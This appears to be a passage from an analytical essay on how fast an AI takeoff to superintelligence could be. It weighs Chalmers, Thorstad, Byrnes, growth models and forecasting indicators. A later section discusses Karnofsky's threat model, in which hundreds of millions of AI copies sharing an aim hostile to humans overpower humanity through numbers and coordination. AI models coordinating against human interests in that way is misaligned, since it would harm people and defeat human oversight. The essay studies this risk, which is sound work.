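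The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 73rd will be about a thousand times as intelligent as the first. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no generation will be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

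These figures depend on intelligence being a quantity, which is doubtful. Chalmers allows for this by saying that the argument needs only some ability that helps a system create successors with more of it, and that brings other important abilities with it. Skill at AI research might be such an ability, but a system could become far better at it without improving as much at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

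To support proportionality, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. Turing's abilities were modestly greater on most scales, yet he helped to design the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. This shows that a small advantage can matter a great deal at a particular moment in a field, but not that equal advantages would keep bringing equal gains through dozens of generations, as the easier ideas run out.

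The philosopher David Thorstad develops this point in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the claim that growth will keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude is extraordinary and needs strong evidence, and that the evidence is against it. In his view, ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually stop every kind of growth. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

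The growth model already includes the increasing difficulty of ideas, so that objection succeeds only if *r* is below 1 or falls below it later. The chess example depends on the scale, because ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger, because neither Good nor Chalmers shows that the slowest step in AI research would speed up along with the rest.

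His objections count most against growth with no nearby limit. A takeoff needs only enough growth to reach superintelligence, which could be ten doublings, and progress could slow throughout and still get there. Chalmers also claims less about speed than the word "singularity" suggests. He uses "soon after" to mean within decades, so all his premises could be true even if takeoff is slow.

### A sudden takeoff from a new kind of AI

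If a superintelligence would differ from humans in kind, someone has to discover how to build such a mind, and the speed of takeoff depends on how that happens. The discovery need not be sudden, because an ability that one system has and another lacks can emerge gradually across the systems between them, as three-digit addition may have done in language models.

In *Foom & Doom* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a sudden takeoff. He expects that language models won't reach superintelligence, and thinks that another kind of AI, which learns more like a human brain, will. Language models become useful early in their development because they imitate what people have written, an advantage that a system that had to work everything out for itself would lack. Byrnes argues that making such a system useful at all would be nearly as hard as making it superintelligent, so it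 would attract little attention until it was almost finished.

AlphaZero shows what a fast takeoff could look like in one narrow field. It began by playing chess at random, and within about four hours of training it was stronger than the best conventional chess program. But this followed years of work on game-playing programs, and chess has exact rules and results that are known immediately.

Byrnes guesses that researchers would need between zero and 30 person-years of work to get from the new approach's first impressive results to superintelligence. On that estimate, a team of 30 would need at most a year. *AI 2027*, on his reading, requires millions of person-years. He also expects the new AI to need relatively little computing power, in which case the shortage of chips that might slow other takeoffs would matter much less.

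One objection is that large advances rarely depend on a single missing idea. Bostrom also considered the possibility of a last key insight suddenly lowering recalcitrance, and a commenter on *Superintelligence 6* replied that this rarely happens on a large scale. Genewein and colleagues include new paradigms among their four routes from AGI to superintelligence, but they attribute past gains in software efficiency mainly to many small improvements, and much less to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

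Another objection is that language models have gone further than many people expected, especially in mathematics. These results do not refute Byrnes, because mathematics has precise problems and automatic checks. But they make it more likely that language models will help to find any new approach, and AI developers would then already have millions of AIs to do research on it. That could make the takeoff even faster, though AI would already be very powerful when it began.

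Byrnes thinks that human brains already use the type of learning that current AI lacks, so his argument doesn't require superintelligence to differ from human intelligence in kind. The difference in kind would be between today's AI and the next, which could then surpass people through speed, memory and numbers. Someone who agrees with DragonGod about human universality could therefore still expect a very sudden takeoff.

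### A takeoff that has to wait for the world

The abstraction barrier, if it exists, would slow takeoff, because AI could get only as far as existing concepts allow and would then have to wait for experiments to supply new ones.

The result might be a series of jumps. Suppose each important new concept takes two years of experiments to find, and AI systems then need only a few weeks to turn it into five doublings of software efficiency. Ten doublings would take about four years, nearly all of it spent on experiments. The takeoff would be moderate in speed but very uneven, and someone who observed only one jump might mistake it for the start of a much faster takeoff.

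Cunningham and colleagues describe similar "growth spurts" that can occur without a barrier. AI may be good at improving only some parts of the software. If a program uses half of a chip's potential, for example, even a perfect improvement can only double its speed. Once AI has improved the parts it can as far as possible, progress slows until someone improves the others.

Waiting for experimental results would take longest outside AI research. An experiment on a new training method might take days or weeks, while one on ageing could take years. An AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research long before it was superhuman at medicine. Since superintelligence requires a large lead in virtually all cognitive domains, becoming superhuman at AI research would not complete the takeoff.

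### Whether the distinction matters for danger

Many people who worry about AI consider the question of kind or degree irrelevant. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), the writer and philanthropist Holden Karnofsky argued that AI would not have to be superintelligent to overpower humanity. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If those copies shared an aim that conflicted with human interests, they could do great damage through numbers and coordination, even if none of them had an idea that a person could not understand.

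This works as an argument that AI could be dangerous. A few hundred million hostile skilled workers would threaten a country even if their minds were no better than those of its own people. But the argument holds only if the AIs share an aim and have some way to act on it, and large numbers alone don't guarantee either.

The distinction still affects what people can forecast. If takeoff comes mainly from more and faster AI researchers, its speed depends on quantities that companies could measure and publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures on how fast software efficiency is growing, how companies divide their research budgets between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. In Tadepalli's model, learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, more than learning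 everything else combined.

Such figures could give years of warning if *r* is below 1 and AI takes over research gradually, or only months if AI suddenly supplies a hundred times as much effort. They would also show whether a slowdown was likely to last. For example, a halt to new data centres would delay a takeoff more if progress depended on experiments than if AI could replace experiments with better thinking.

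A sudden improvement in research taste would be harder to predict, because companies could begin to advance several times as fast without adding chips or AI researchers. The earliest sign might be that experiments proposed by AI succeed more often than those proposed by the best human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The comparison covers decisions within existing projects, so it is weaker evidence of the ability to choose a new direction.

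A gap in understanding would weaken warnings in another way. People could see that a new training method worked but not why, so they could not tell whether it was close to its limit or would keep bringing improvements. They might then have to rely on AI systems to forecast AI progress.

If Byrnes is right, measurements of current AI would give almost no warning, because the first superintelligence would not be a language model and might come from a small team with few chips. Governments that waited for the usual indicators to rise before preparing would then have less than a year to act, and perhaps only weeks.
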